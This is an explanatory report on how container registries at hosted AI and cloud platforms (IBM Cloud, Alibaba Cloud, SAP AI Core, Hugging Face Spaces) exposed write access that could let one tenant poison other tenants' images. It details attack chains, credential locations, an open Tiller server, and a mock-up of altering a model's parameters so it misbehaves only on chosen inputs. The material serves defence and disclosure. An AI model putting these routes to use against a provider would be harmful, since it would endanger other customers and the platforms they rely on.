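# Shared container registries as a route between customers of AI platforms

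## How images move from build to run on a hosted AI platform

A container image is a packaged filesystem with a start-up configuration, and a container is a running copy of it, partly isolated from everything else on the same machine. A container registry is a server that stores images and sends them out on request. Companies that host AI models, apps and agents for other people package each customer's upload as an image, keep the image in a registry, and start containers from it on machines that many customers share.

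Anyone who can write to the registry can replace an image, and whoever starts that image next runs the replacement. Security researchers call this image poisoning. Several times between 2022 and 2026, researchers broke out of their own workload on a hosted platform and found a way into a registry that other customers, or tenants, depended on. Sometimes they could only read from it, but sometimes they could also write to it, and so could have put their own code into other tenants' containers. Providers have three main defences: credentials that give access to only a small part of the registry, a separate repository for each tenant, and signatures that a cluster checks before it runs an image. How much each of them protects depends on the route an image takes from a customer's files to a running machine.

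### From a customer's files to an image

Replicate runs customers' models behind a web interface. Its guide, *Push your own model*, starts with a directory that holds a trained model's weights and code. The customer adds a configuration file listing the Python version and packages, and a short Python file with one function that loads the model and another that runs a prediction. An open-source tool, Cog, then turns the directory into an image. If the weights are in the directory, as the guide recommends, Cog copies them too, so the finished image contains both the model and its code. To publish a model, Cog checks the configuration, builds the image, names it, compresses its parts and uploads them to Replicate's registry, according to the Cog developers' documentation, which Mintlify hosts.

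In that case the builder, the machine or service that makes the image, is the customer's own computer. Other platforms use a cloud service. In *Module 1*, part of a workshop on Amazon's AgentCore service for running AI agents, an Amazon build service reads the customer's source code, builds the image inside the customer's own cloud account and uploads it to Amazon's registry. AgentCore then fetches the image from there. Hugging Face, a site where people share models and apps, instead builds images on its own infrastructure. A customer of Spaces, its app-hosting service, can supply a Dockerfile, a text file of build instructions, for Hugging Face to follow.

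Some instructions in a Dockerfile run while the builder is making the image, and another names the program to start when the image runs as a container. Hugging Face's *Docker Spaces* gives an example of a build instruction that reads one of the customer's secrets from a temporary file and uses it in a web request. In the running container, the same secrets appear as environment variables. The platform therefore runs the customer's commands in two environments, which may have quite different protections. The builder runs untrusted customer code with network access, and it must also be able to upload to the registry.

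### Layers, manifests, tags and digests

The builder uploads an image as a set of linked files. *OCI*, documentation for the package server peryx, describes an image as a small tree with three kinds of part: layers, which are compressed pieces of the filesystem; a configuration file, which records how to start the container; and a manifest, which lists the layers and the configuration. The Open Container Initiative's *OCI Distribution Spec*, the industry standard for registries, uses "push" for uploading these parts and "pull" for downloading them.

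Each part has a digest, a cryptographic hash of its bytes. The manifest refers to the other parts by their digests, so for an image with configuration *c* and layers *L*₁ to *L*ₙ, the digest of the whole image is

*D* = H(manifest), where the manifest contains H(*c*), H(*L*₁), …, H(*L*ₙ).

Changing one byte in a layer changes that layer's hash, which changes the manifest and therefore its digest, *D*. For practical purposes, nobody can make a different image with the same digest.

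Digests are long and hard to read, so people mostly use tags, which are labels such as "latest" or "v1" that point to a digest. A repository is a named collection of versions of one image; on Replicate, its name combines the customer's username and the model's name. According to ORAS's *Understanding References in the Open Container Initiative (OCI) Standard*, a full reference to an image consists of the registry, the repository within it, and either a tag or a digest. Whoever can push to the repository can usually move a tag to another digest without changing the reference.

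The route ends at a node, one of the machines in a cluster on which containers run. Many clusters run on Kubernetes, an open-source system for managing containers across machines. According to Kubernetes' *Images*, the software that runs containers on a node contacts the registry, resolves the tag to a digest, downloads any layers the node does not already have, and starts the container. If the image reference has no tag, Kubernetes uses "latest". If it has both a tag and a digest, Kubernetes uses only the digest.

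### Where the registry credentials sit

Every machine that uses a private registry needs a registry credential, such as a password, token or cloud identity that the registry accepts. The builder needs one that lets it push images. AWS's *Runtime Permissions* describes two roles for AgentCore, one for the service that builds and pushes images and one for the running agent. A customer's agent therefore does not run under the identity that can replace its image.

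To let nodes pull images, an operator can store a credential in the node's configuration or install a plugin that fetches one when the node needs a particular image. Microsoft's *Implement security controls for Azure Container Instances* explains that a customer on the Azure cloud can attach an identity to a group of containers and grant that identity the AcrPull role, which lets it pull images from a private registry.

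Kubernetes also lets operators store a registry credential in the cluster as a pull secret. A workload can use only the pull secrets in its own namespace (a named partition of the cluster), and the Kubernetes developers advise a separate credential for each tenant when several share a cluster. The cluster uses the secret to pull images, but the secret commonly holds a registry username and password, so anyone who reads it can also push images if that account can.

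The provider's release pipeline, the automated system that builds and publishes the provider's own software, also has a credential. Cog's developers, in documentation hosted by Mintlify, advise anyone publishing from such a pipeline to keep registry tokens in its secret store and replace them regularly. A provider's pipeline needs these precautions and more, because its credential can be used to replace the images that the provider runs for everyone.

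### Pull and push as separate rights

Docker's *Registry authentication* explains how a registry grants access, using a user, jlhawn, who wants to push to a repository named samalba/my-app. The registry refuses the first attempt and returns the scope that the request needs:

`repository:samalba/my-app:pull,push`

The scope names a type of resource, a particular resource of that type, and the actions requested. The user's software takes it to an authorization server, which looks up what jlhawn may do in that repository and issues a token. The actions in the token are the overlap between what the software requested and what jlhawn actually holds:

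token = requested ∩ granted

The token grants whichever of the pull and push rights jlhawn has, which may be both, only pull, or neither. If jlhawn lacks a right, the authorization server still issues a token without it instead of returning an error. If the missing right is push, the registry refuses the request when the software tries to push with that token.

The specification of these scopes, of which Debian hosts a copy, defines pull as read access and push as write access. The two are separate because different machines need them. A builder has to upload to one repository, while a node that runs containers normally has no reason to upload anything. A thief with pull rights can copy another customer's code and, on a platform such as Replicate, the model weights inside the image, while a thief with push rights can change what that customer runs.

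The token exchange does not narrow an account's permissions, so an account that may push to every repository will get a push token for whichever one it names. The exchange is also optional, and an operator can run an internal registry that accepts pushes from any machine on the network without a login.

### One tag, two digests

Suppose a customer publishes an app under the tag "v1", which points to digest A, and the platform runs twenty containers of it on five nodes. An attacker with push rights uploads a different image, digest B, under the same tag, so the registry now resolves "v1" to B. The twenty containers are unaffected because they started from A and its files are already on their nodes. Then traffic rises and the platform adds a sixth node. That node has never held the image, so it pulls "v1" and gets B. The customer has changed nothing, and their configuration still reads "v1".

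Restarts are a little more complicated. Kubernetes has a setting, the pull policy, that determines when a node contacts the registry, and its default depends on how the reference is written. With the defaults, the attack would play out like this:

| Reference in the configuration | Default policy | Restart on a node that holds A | Start on a new node |
|---|---|---|---|
| "latest", or no tag | Contact the registry at every start | B | B |
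| Another tag, such as "v1" | Pull only if the node lacks the image | A | B |
| Digest A | Pull only if the node lacks the image | A | A |

In the case shown in the middle row, a customer can end up with some containers running the original code and some running the attacker's. The Kubernetes developers warn about this mix of old and new code, but as a nuisance of ordinary updates rather than as an attack. They also recommend that clusters with several tenants force a registry check every time a container starts, so that one tenant cannot start a private image that a node fetched for another. The advice is sound, but it makes the node look up the tag again each time, so the "v1" case starts to behave like the "latest" case and a poisoned tag spreads sooner.

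### Four conditions for poisoning

The example works only if four things are true together:

1. Write access: the attacker can push to the repository.
2. A movable reference: the platform finds the image through a tag, or some other pointer that the attacker can redirect.
3. A fresh pull: some machine fetches the image after the swap.
4. No check of what was pulled: nothing compares the image with an independent record of what it should be before it runs.

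Removing any one of these conditions closes this route. Some platforms already do so in ordinary operation, whether or not they intended it as a defence. According to AWS's *DeployedImage*, when a customer of Amazon's model-hosting service, SageMaker, names an image by tag, SageMaker resolves the tag to a digest for the hosted model. The digest still identifies the original image if somebody later moves the tag. According to Google Cloud's *ModelContainerSpec*, its model-serving platform copies the image into internal storage when the customer uploads the model, and does not use the original path afterwards. An attacker who later overwrote the image in the customer's repository would not change that copy. Google's internal copy now needs the same protection, but an attacker can no longer use a stolen customer credential to reach the running model this way.

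When a node pulls an image, its software can confirm that the downloaded bytes match the digest the registry gave it. This check does not catch the swap in the example, because the registry gave the node digest B and the bytes match B. To catch the swap, the node needs something that does not come from the altered tag, such as a digest written into the deployment or a signature from the legitimate builder.

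Attackers have used the sequence in practice. Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that someone used a publisher account to push malicious images to a security tool's repository.

### Tenant images and platform images

The number of people a poisoned image harms depends mostly on whose image it is. A tenant image comes from one customer's code or model. If an attacker replaces it, the victims are that customer and the users of its app. A platform image is one the provider makes and runs for many customers, such as a helper program that runs beside every workload or a base image for customers' own images.

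On a platform with 5,000 customers, each with one image, an attacker whose credential covers a single tenant's repository can harm one customer. A credential that covers every tenant's repository exposes all 5,000, but the attacker has to overwrite 5,000 images to reach them. Wiz, a cloud security company, found roughly this kind of access at Hugging Face, where a build machine could overwrite any image in a registry that other customers shared. An attacker who can push to a helper image that runs beside every workload could reach all 5,000 customers by overwriting that one image. *Lost in Normalization* (2026), the summary of a Black Hat Asia talk, describes an example from Azure. The speakers gained write access to a production registry that Azure Container Instances itself used, and they concluded that an attacker could potentially have poisoned official images across the whole service.

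An attack through a base image spreads more slowly and is harder to clean up. A poisoned base image leaves existing tenant images unchanged, but each customer's next build produces a new image that contains the attacker's code and has a valid digest. Pinning the finished tenant image by digest would not help, because the digest is computed after the code is already in the image.

### A registry joins environments that networks keep apart

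The harm can extend beyond other customers. In June 2026, two Wiz researchers gave a talk on registry poisoning at the fwd:cloudsec conference, drawing on work at Alibaba Cloud, IBM Cloud, SAP, Hugging Face and Azure. *Push-Pull-Pwn* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) describes the registry as a single source of truth for production, staging and development across customer environments. (Staging is a copy of a service where the provider tests changes before customers see them.) This centralization is convenient for the engineers who run the service, but it also gives an attacker a path between environments that are otherwise isolated, including the personal machines of the provider's developers.

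Even if a provider blocks all network traffic from a customer's container to its staging cluster, and from staging to its developers' laptops, its firewalls must still let all of them pull images from the registry. An attacker who replaces an image there does not need to connect to any of these environments. Each one fetches the attacker's code over a permitted connection and runs it with whatever access that environment has. The attacker begins as an ordinary customer and moves inward, which Ben-Sasson and Ohfeld distinguish from a traditional supply-chain attack, in which malicious code typically enters through an outside supplier.

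The talk identifies a connection that network diagrams tend to leave out, but whether an attacker can use it, and how far, depends on the provider. For an attack to spread between staging and production, both have to pull the same image, or images from repositories that the same credential can write to. If the provider keeps tenants' images and its internal tools in separate registries with no shared credential, poisoning the tenants' registry harms only customers. A laptop is at risk only if a developer pulls the altered image and runs it.

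### Why AI services are exposed

Attackers usually have to find a way to run code on a target's machines, but a hosted AI platform already lets them do this because running customers' code is its product. Web hosts have faced the same problem for decades, and much of what protects them applies here too. Models add a complication because they look like data but, Wiz argues, are in practice code. Many models come in pickle, a Python file format that can execute arbitrary instructions when loaded. At the time of Wiz's research, Hugging Face scanned these files and flagged dangerous ones, but still let users run them on its infrastructure because so many people relied on the format.

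A customer can therefore run code on such a platform through a model file, an app, or the instructions for building the app. All of these put the customer close to the registry, because the builder has to reach it to push images and the node has to reach it to pull them. Often the container's isolation separates the customer's code from the registry credential, and researchers have broken that too. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, an earlier talk by Ben-Sasson, describes how Wiz used one flaw in widely used GPU software to escape from containers at Azure, DigitalOcean and Replicate. Each attempt began with a standard customer workload. One had minor impact, another let the researchers move further into the provider's systems until its defenders responded, and one gave them control of the entire service.

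## Registry passwords inside shared clusters: IBM Cloud, Alibaba Cloud and SAP AI Core

Hosted databases had this problem before AI platforms did. A company that hosts PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, can run each customer's copy in a container and pull the image from the company's private registry. Customers should only be able to send queries. In 2022, Wiz's researchers got past that limit at IBM Cloud and then at Alibaba Cloud, and in each provider's cluster they found credentials for its registry. Just over a year later, they also found registry credentials in SAP AI Core, a service for training and running AI models.

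### IBM Cloud: a refused push and a way around it

Wiz's *Hell's Keychain*, published in December 2022, describes a chain of three secrets in IBM Cloud Databases for PostgreSQL. The researchers began as ordinary customers with their own database. A flaw in a function that IBM had added to PostgreSQL let them act as the database's administrator, and with that access they could run commands in the database's container.

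The first secret, already in that container, was a token for the cluster's control interface. Kubernetes can give workloads such tokens, and this one allowed more access than a database needs. The researchers could use it to read the configuration of the workloads in their namespace, all of which appeared to belong to their own account. They could also read any secret in the namespace if they knew its name, but they could not list the names. However, a workload that runs a private image has to name its pull secret in its configuration, so the researchers looked up the name there, "pipeline", and requested the secret.

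The pull secret held credentials for four registry addresses. The key's entry in IBM's identity service appeared to grant both read and write access, which would have let anyone with the secret poison images. The researchers logged in and tried to push a harmless dummy image, but the registry rejected it. The entry was inaccurate, and in practice they could use the key to pull images but not replace them.

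The key could still pull hundreds of images belonging to IBM's managed database services. The researchers downloaded only the few running in their own namespace and searched them for forgotten passwords. They searched each layer separately, because a file that one layer adds and a later layer deletes is invisible in the running container but still present in the download. The passwords they found were in the metadata. Each image included a history of the commands that built it, which anyone who pulled the image could read, and some of those commands fetched files from an internal server with the password written into the command.

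This gave them the third secret, credentials for an internal artifact repository, which is a server that stores packages and other build files. The researchers were able to connect to it from a customer's database, even though a database has no reason to reach the provider's build servers. They logged in and created a few files in the repositories that IBM used to build its PostgreSQL image. Wiz concluded that it could have overwritten files in packages that IBM would then have installed on every PostgreSQL instance. Creating a file is slightly weaker evidence of this than replacing one, because some artifact servers treat overwriting as a separate permission, but it is much stronger evidence than a credential's label.

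The registry's refusal therefore protected IBM's customers less than it first seemed to. An attacker who could alter a package in the artifact repository would not need permission to push images. The next time IBM built the database image, its own builder would download the altered package, include the attacker's code in the image, and push it with a valid credential. As with a poisoned base image, the digest would be valid, and so would any signature the builder added to the image.

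That limits the usefulness of advice that Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, gave in Dark Reading's *IBM Cloud Supply Chain Vulnerability Showcases New Threat Class*. He recommended that cloud customers consider having their clusters verify image signatures to prevent such attacks entirely. Signatures work well against someone who pushes a false image straight to the registry. They would help against the route that the researchers demonstrated at IBM only if something also checked the packages going into the build.

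Luttwak also told Dark Reading that an attacker could have gained write access to the central image repository. Taken literally, this conflicts with the company's technical account, in which the push to the registry failed and the write to the build repositories succeeded. The technical account is more reliable because it describes the tests. Luttwak may have meant that controlling what goes into the images amounts to controlling the images, which is fair, but a defender who heard only his statement would fix the wrong credential.

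### Alibaba Cloud: a pull credential that could also push

Wiz began researching Alibaba Cloud in November 2022, about two months after IBM had finished its fixes. *#BrokenSesame* covers two Alibaba Cloud services: ApsaraDB RDS for PostgreSQL, which hosts databases, and AnalyticDB for PostgreSQL, a data warehouse. The customer's container had no network access to the cluster's control interface, so the researchers could not request a pull secret from inside it, as they had at IBM, and had to escape the container first. In AnalyticDB, they moved into a neighboring maintenance container that had broad privileges on the node, and from there onto the node itself.

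Every Kubernetes node runs an agent called the kubelet, which has its own identity in the cluster. On Alibaba Cloud's nodes, that identity had permission to read secrets and list workloads, including those of other tenants. One secret held the credential the cluster used to pull images from Alibaba Cloud's private registry. Wiz's researchers tested the credential and found that it allowed writing to the registry as well as reading from it. Wiz does not describe the test step by step or report replacing any image.

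Anyone who takes over a node can expect to pull whatever that node can pull. The credential did not also need the right to push. This mistake is easy to make and hard to notice, because every pull succeeds without logging an error, and nobody has a reason to check the credential until somebody tries to push. Alibaba Cloud fixed the problem by restricting the registry account to pulling.

The researchers could already reach other customers without the right to push images to the registry. When they repeated the exercise in ApsaraDB RDS, they found several tenants' databases on the same node, and stopped there to avoid touching other people's data. But ApsaraDB RDS and AnalyticDB pulled from the same registry, and the AnalyticDB credential worked for both. Wiz gives the example of an RDS PostgreSQL image, belonging to another service, that it could have overwritten. An attacker who entered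 through the data warehouse could thus have put code into a separate database product, in clusters the attacker had never entered. The container escape already endangered the other tenants on the shared node, and the push right extended the danger to tenants on every other node. The Hacker News described the danger as control over other tenants' databases on the shared node, which leaves out the tenants the registry added.

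A replaced image would probably have spread slowly. Wiz published an excerpt from one workload's configuration, in which the policy is to pull an image only if the node lacks it. As in the "v1" example, only nodes that didn't already have the image would have fetched the attacker's copy. Wiz blacked out the image reference, so an outsider cannot tell whether it gave a tag or was safely pinned to a digest.

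An attacker would have gained more from replacing some images than others. ApsaraDB RDS started a new container for almost every management task on a customer's database, and the container that checked whether a database could be upgraded had enough privilege to control the node. If its image came from the same registry, an attacker who replaced it would not have needed to escape from a container a second time. When a customer ran the upgrade check on any node that had fetched the altered image, the attacker's code would have run with those privileges.

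Besides fixing the registry account, Alibaba Cloud cut the kubelet's permissions to a minimum and put its own hardened containers around customers' databases. It also deleted a set of access keys that the build process had left on the AnalyticDB nodes, some of them in a command history file, and replaced all its secrets with new, more restricted ones. The researchers hadn't needed those keys because the pull secret was enough, whereas at IBM they had found the decisive password in build leftovers.

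### SAP AI Core: registry passwords on an open server

At both database providers, the researchers needed a software flaw to run their own code. SAP AI Core routinely runs customers' code because it trains and runs their models. For Wiz's *SAPwned*, published in July 2024, the researchers signed up with basic permissions and submitted a workflow file, and SAP's cluster ran their program.

A proxy beside each customer's workload blocked nearly all connections to SAP's internal services. The cluster also applied admission checks, which are rules enforced before a container can run, and these rejected the obviously dangerous settings that the researchers tried. But the checks allowed two other settings. One let the researchers see into the proxy and obtain its access token. The other let them run under the proxy's own user identity, whose traffic was exempt from the restrictions. They could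 then connect to the internal network and find out which services responded.

The researchers also found Tiller, the server part of an old version of Helm, a tool for installing software on Kubernetes. By default, Tiller accepts requests without a login. When the researchers queried it, they got back credentials for SAP's internal container registry and for its Artifactory server, which stores packages and builds. The credentials may have been there because Helm keeps the settings of each installation, which often include passwords. According to Wiz, both sets of credentials gave read and write access. An attacker could have replaced finished images in the registry or targeted the builds in Artifactory, much as the researchers had reached the components used to build images at IBM.

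None of this required escaping a container or compromising a node. The passwords were on a deployment server, so limiting the nodes' pull secrets, the right remedy at Alibaba Cloud, would not have helped.

Tiller accepted commands as well as queries. The researchers had it install a package that started a workload with cluster-administrator rights, which let them read the cluster's secrets. One was a key to SAP's images on Google Container Registry, a registry service for Google's cloud customers. Wiz says it confirmed that this key could both read and write. SAP had kept images in two registries run by different companies, and the researchers could reach both through one open server in one cluster.

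The cluster also held customers' registry credentials. SAP (2026), in its guide to AI Core, has customers supply a Docker repository for their custom images and register its secret with the service. The service separates groups of resources by Kubernetes namespace, which restricts ordinary workloads but not a cluster administrator. The researchers showed this by storing credentials for Amazon's cloud, SAP's HANA database and Docker Hub, a large public registry, in their own account and then reading all three in plain text. Wiz says the same administrator rights would have let them read other customers' secrets.

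A stolen Docker Hub credential lets an attacker reach beyond the systems SAP controls. If a customer had registered the same password it used to publish images, a thief could replace images that the customer ran on its own servers or gave to other people. SAP could not limit the credential's permissions for the customer, and fixing SAP's cluster would not revoke it. Researchers have since found customers' registry credentials at other providers too.

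SAP needed two rounds of fixes to close the route. Wiz reported its findings on January 25, 2024, and on February 16 SAP fixed the first vulnerability and replaced the relevant secrets. Twelve days later, Wiz reported that it had bypassed the patch with two new vulnerabilities. SAP deployed fixes for all the vulnerabilities on May 15, 111 days after the first report. Wiz published its findings in July. SC Media's *SAP AI Core flaws show risks of training AI in shared environments* gives the same order of events.

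Replacing the secrets in February was necessary because it made any stolen copies useless. But if the server that gave them out had stayed open, the next visitor would have received the new ones. Wiz does not say whether its second route led to the new registry credentials. It argues that SAP's internal services should have required their own logins, so that getting past the proxy would have caused a minor incident rather than a takeover.

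Wiz thought AI services were more prone to such failures because they run customers' code by design. *SAP security holes raise questions about the rush to AI* (Schuman, 2024) quotes Jeff Pollard, an analyst at Forrester Research, who saw faults of configuration and infrastructure that could endanger data in any cloud. Pollard's view fits the registry better, since a password with write access was also within reach at Alibaba Cloud, in a service unrelated to AI, for much the same reason. Wiz's point holds only for the start of the attack chain, where the researchers needed no flaw to run their code.

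### What customers heard

Neither IBM nor Alibaba Cloud found signs that anyone except Wiz had used these routes. Kovacs reported in *IBM Cloud Vulnerability Exposed Users to Supply Chain Attacks* that IBM had found no evidence of malicious exploitation and had told customers in its advisory that it had applied the fixes automatically. In the same advisory, IBM treated every instance of the database service as potentially affected and dated the fixes to August 22 and September 3, 2022, according to a news article that Vulners reproduces. Alibaba Cloud told Wiz that, according to its logs, all the relevant activity came from Wiz's researchers, and confirmed that no customer data had been compromised.

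These statements carry some weight because both companies had noticed the researchers at work. IBM's security team detected them within a day, asked them to stop, and let them resume in July. But a broad scan of the internal network set off IBM's alerts, and such scans are easy to notice. An intruder who only pulled images with a valid registry credential would look much like an ordinary node. Wiz also does not say how long the credentials had been exposed before its researchers arrived, so readers cannot judge how far back the logs would have to go.

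Wiz states that "No customer data was compromised" in the SAP case. In the same post, Wiz says that the researchers gained access to customers' private files, and includes part of a file listing sorted by customer. These statements are consistent only if "compromised" means that somebody misused the data. Schuman reports that SAP said it had fixed all the problems before Wiz published. *Vulnerabilities Affecting SAP AI Services*, by Onapsis, which sells security products for SAP systems, adds that customers did not need to change anything and that SAP did not need to issue a Security Note.

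Alibaba Cloud's own notices did not mention that a registry was involved, or that one tenant could have overwritten images that other tenants ran. *Statement on the Vulnerability of a PostgreSQL Open Source Plug-in*, from April 2023, describes a flaw in a database plug-in, lists the affected products, and says that nobody had exploited it in real life. A version from January 2024, *Impacts of a vulnerability detected in an open source extension*, says much the same. Customers often had no other official record to consult. The IBM flaw received no CVE identifier, the standard catalog number for a publicly known vulnerability, and Kovacs notes that this is typical for flaws in cloud services.

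### Write access and a poisoned image

Accounts of these cases tend to treat being able to change an image as having changed one. Kovacs, in *SAP AI Core Vulnerabilities Allowed Service Takeover, Customer Data Access*, wrote that the researchers "managed to read and modify" SAP's images. Wiz itself lists what its access allowed, and does not report altering any image that SAP or its customers ran. Researchers have good reason not to, because pushing a modified image to a production repository would soon run their code on the machines of people who never agreed to it.

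The researchers therefore established the first of the four conditions for poisoning, write access, for Alibaba Cloud and SAP but not for IBM's registry. The other three conditions stayed largely untested. Wiz does not say whether SAP's workloads referred to their images by tag or by digest, or whether any of the three clusters would have checked where an altered image came from before running it. Probably nothing would have stopped an altered image, since few operators verified signatures at the time, but this is a guess about common practice.

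IBM's case shows that guessing from partial evidence can overstate or understate a risk. The researchers had a key labeled read-write, and if they had trusted the label, they would have reported that they could poison IBM's images directly. They tried one push, and it was refused. If they had stopped there, they would have concluded that the images were safe and missed the build servers.

The distinction should not reassure the provider much until it has checked its images. Revoking the stolen credential prevents further pushes, but any poisoned image the attacker has already pushed stays in the registry, and nodes keep pulling it. If the builder recorded the digest of every image it made, and kept the record where the stolen credential gave no access, the provider can find any replacement by comparing that record with what the registry now serves. This comparison would have worked at Alibaba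 Cloud and for SAP's registries. It would have missed an attack through IBM's artifact repository, because the builder would have made the bad image and recorded its digest as genuine. IBM would have had to check the packages against their original sources and rebuild the images.

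## Hugging Face Spaces: a build step that could overwrite other customers' images

In April 2024, Wiz published an account of how a customer of Hugging Face's Spaces app service could overwrite other customers' images from inside an ordinary build. The researchers supplied only a Dockerfile, as any customer can. They did not have to look for a registry password like the ones they had found and used at IBM, Alibaba Cloud and SAP.

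### Start-up code and build code

Wiz's researchers first put their code in the instruction that sets which program runs when the finished container starts. The code ran, and they explored the container but found it "quite restrictive and isolated". They then moved the code into a build instruction, thinking the builder might be a different environment.

From inside the build, the researchers listed the machine's network connections and saw one to an internal registry, where the builder was uploading the layers of their image. The registry also served other customers, and the researchers found that they could pull and overwrite every image on it.

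*Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns, Sander et al., 2023) explains that a builder makes layers by running the Dockerfile's commands and saving the resulting filesystem changes. To install a Python package, the builder has to run the installer, so Hugging Face was running customers' code before there was a finished app to isolate.

The researchers did not need to escape from a container to attack Spaces, though they used escape techniques in a separate attack on Hugging Face's model-serving systems. In TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024), Wiz's Ami Luttwak argued that containers are too weak a barrier between tenants. He may be right, but the Spaces attack did not test that barrier. A stronger sandbox around the finished app would not have stopped the attack, nor would a stronger sandbox around the build if the build could still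 reach a registry that accepted the researchers' pushes.

A build is usually over in minutes, but that is enough time for an attacker to push an image. A provider might still guard the build less carefully than the running app, which may stay up for months and take requests from strangers. The attacker need not be the customer who started the build. Many packages run scripts during installation, so an honest customer who installs a malicious package runs the attacker's code in the build. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) describes one such attack, Shai-Hulud 2, which spread through JavaScript packages. Of the 6,943 compromised machines GitGuardian analyzed, 59% were automated build and release machines rather than personal computers.

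### What an attacker could have done with the images

Push access is more dangerous when an attacker can also pull, because they can download the real app, change a small part of it and upload the result. An attacker with only push access has to write a substitute app from scratch, and its users may notice.

On an AI platform, that small part could be the model. Oliveira and Fiser simulated this in their own mock-up for *Silent Sabotage*, a study for the security company Trend Micro. They pulled an image from an open registry, extracted a model, altered its parameters, and pushed the repackaged image back. The model was stored in ONNX, a common format for exchanging models, which has no built-in signature that would expose the change. A model altered this way can give normal answers except on inputs the attacker has chosen.

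Pulling alone would also have exposed any passwords customers had left in their images. Dahlmanns and colleagues found private keys or other secrets in 8.5% of the 337,171 images they analyzed from Docker Hub and from private registries open to the internet.

Wiz describes the risk as extending to "more of Hugging Face's customers" in its main account, but to all of them in its shorter incident record. The narrower claim is safer to rely on.

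It is also unclear whether the researchers ever replaced an image there. In 2024, Wiz said the access made overwriting possible, and Black Hat's *Isolation or Hallucination* (2024), the summary of a talk on the same research, likewise lists what the team "could" have done. The summary of Ben-Sasson's 2026 talk does say that the team poisoned cloud images with its own code in multiple engagements. It lists Hugging Face among the talk's five case studies but does not match the poisoned images to providers.

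### What Wiz says about the login

Wiz attributes the problem to "insufficient scoping", meaning access was broader than it should have been, and classifies it as a network isolation issue. It recommends "enforcing authentication even for internal container registries" and, more generally, limiting access to them.

Wiz does not say whether Hugging Face's registry required a login, though that recommendation could suggest it did not. Wiz's description fits both a registry that accepted pushes from any machine on the network and one that required a login the build already had.

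The two faults need different fixes. If the registry had no login, adding one would help only if the customer's commands could not use it too. A builder that uploads images has to hold a credential, and if the customer's code can read that credential or send requests through the program that holds it, the registry will authenticate the attacker. If the registry already had a login, the provider would have to restrict what that login could do.

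In an older case, the researcher did report that the login was missing. LGTM, Semmle's code-analysis service, built its users' software to examine it. *Docker Registry HTTP API v2 exposed in HTTP without authentication* (thehackerish, 2020) reports that code running in LGTM's build container could reach a registry on another machine, probably the one hosting the container. The researcher downloaded a repository and began an upload, and the registry issued an upload number without requiring a password. The researcher stopped there to avoid altering Semmle's images. The upload number is good evidence of write access, though weaker than a completed push.

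The report on LGTM recommends requiring a login, encrypting connections and limiting which network ports the build may use, but says the port limits might be hard to apply because of the build sandbox's purpose. Builds download packages from all over the internet, so many will fail if an operator cuts off their network access completely.

### Why the builder is a weak point

The builder runs a customer's untrusted instructions and pushes the result to a registry that the rest of the platform trusts. Combining these two jobs is risky, and most other machines do only one of them. Nodes run untrusted code but only need to pull images, while the provider's release pipeline pushes images built mainly from its staff's code.

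Build tools were developed for companies that build their own software. In that setting, one machine can reasonably both compile the code and upload the image, because whoever wrote the code could probably get it into production anyway. A hosting platform that uses the same arrangement treats its customers as if they were trusted employees.

### Taking the push out of the build

A provider can separate the two jobs by having a trusted process, outside the build, collect the finished image and push it. It might work like this:

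1. The platform starts a disposable machine for a single build. The machine has no registry credential and no network route to any registry that accepts pushes.
2. The customer's instructions run there, and the builder saves the finished image as a file in storage set aside for that build.
3. The platform shuts the machine down, so none of the customer's code is still running.
4. On another machine, a small publishing program reads the file, checks its format, calculates its digests and pushes it to the registry.

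The publisher has to choose the repository from the platform's own record of who requested the build. Suppose customer A builds an image and labels it as customer B's app. If the publisher uses that label to choose the repository, it will overwrite B's image with A's, using a valid credential, and the separation will not have protected B.

The publisher must also treat the image as data and never start it. Reading the file still carries some risk, because an attacker controls its contents and may find a bug in the software that unpacks it. But the provider can review and test one small program, which it cannot do for every customer's Dockerfile. The builder still needs base images, which it can pull from a read-only copy.

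The main drawback is an extra copy of each image, and images that contain models can be large. Moving 20 gigabytes over a 10-gigabit connection takes at least 16 seconds. A developer who rebuilds an app all day would notice this delay, though it is short compared with the time it takes to install the packages.

A design that takes less work leaves the push inside the build but gives it a short-lived credential for that customer's repository alone, so each customer needs a separate repository. Either design would have protected other customers from the attack on Spaces. But if the push stays inside the build, a customer's code could use the credential to upload something other than what the builder made, and the provider's record of where that image came from would then be wrong.

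Wiz did not go this far. Its recommendations concern who may reach the registry, not which process should do the pushing.

### What Hugging Face said it fixed

Hugging Face published its own account alongside Wiz's and wrote that it had "resolved all issues related to the exploit". It traced the problem to pickle files, and much of the post describes its policy towards them, including its efforts to move users to Safetensors, a safer format. Hugging Face had also divided up and strengthened the areas where models are used.

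None of this addresses the attack on Spaces, which did not involve a pickle file. Even if every customer had switched to Safetensors, a Dockerfile could still have run commands during a build. Hugging Face does not mention the registry or the build step. It mentions Spaces once, as a product in which it automatically fixes problems that Wiz's scanning software finds.

The registry was probably among the issues Hugging Face fixed, since Wiz says the two companies worked together on mitigation and TechTarget reports that the providers addressed the weaknesses. But outsiders cannot tell whether Hugging Face added a login, narrowed an existing one, blocked the network route or moved the push elsewhere. The company also does not say whether it checked the images already in the registry for earlier tampering. According to Wiz, a penetration test was still under way at the time of publication to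 confirm that the fixes were sufficient. Hugging Face disclosed more about a July 2026 intrusion, for which it published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

### How common open write access is

Oliveira and Fiser scanned the public IPv4 internet and found 8,817 supposedly private registries that required no login. Of these, 6,259 (71%) appeared to let strangers push images. The scan dates from 2024 or early 2025, since the researchers compare its results with 2023 and Trend Micro was citing them by May 2025.

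Oliveira and Fiser sent different kinds of web request and judged from the responses whether a push would work, without trying one. IBM's registry, which refused a push from a key labeled read-write, is a reason to be careful with such indirect evidence. But they also cite an independent researcher who tried to upload harmless images to 4,569 open registries and succeeded at 3,719, or 81%, which makes their own estimate look reasonable. Registries are usually open because the software does not restrict writing by default, as Dahlmanns and colleagues note, so an operator who never sets up a login leaves the registry open to everyone who can reach it.

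*Secrets At Sea* (Ferry and Valadon, 2025) gives a newer count. The two GitGuardian researchers found about 4,500 registries using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and MerkleMap, which searches website certificates. They did not publish how many of the registries accepted pushes.

| Source | Date of scan | Open registries | Accepting pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahlmanns and colleagues | August 1, 2022 | 8,076 | Judged likely, no count |
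| Dahlmanns and colleagues | August 6, 2022 | 5,656 | Judged likely, no count |
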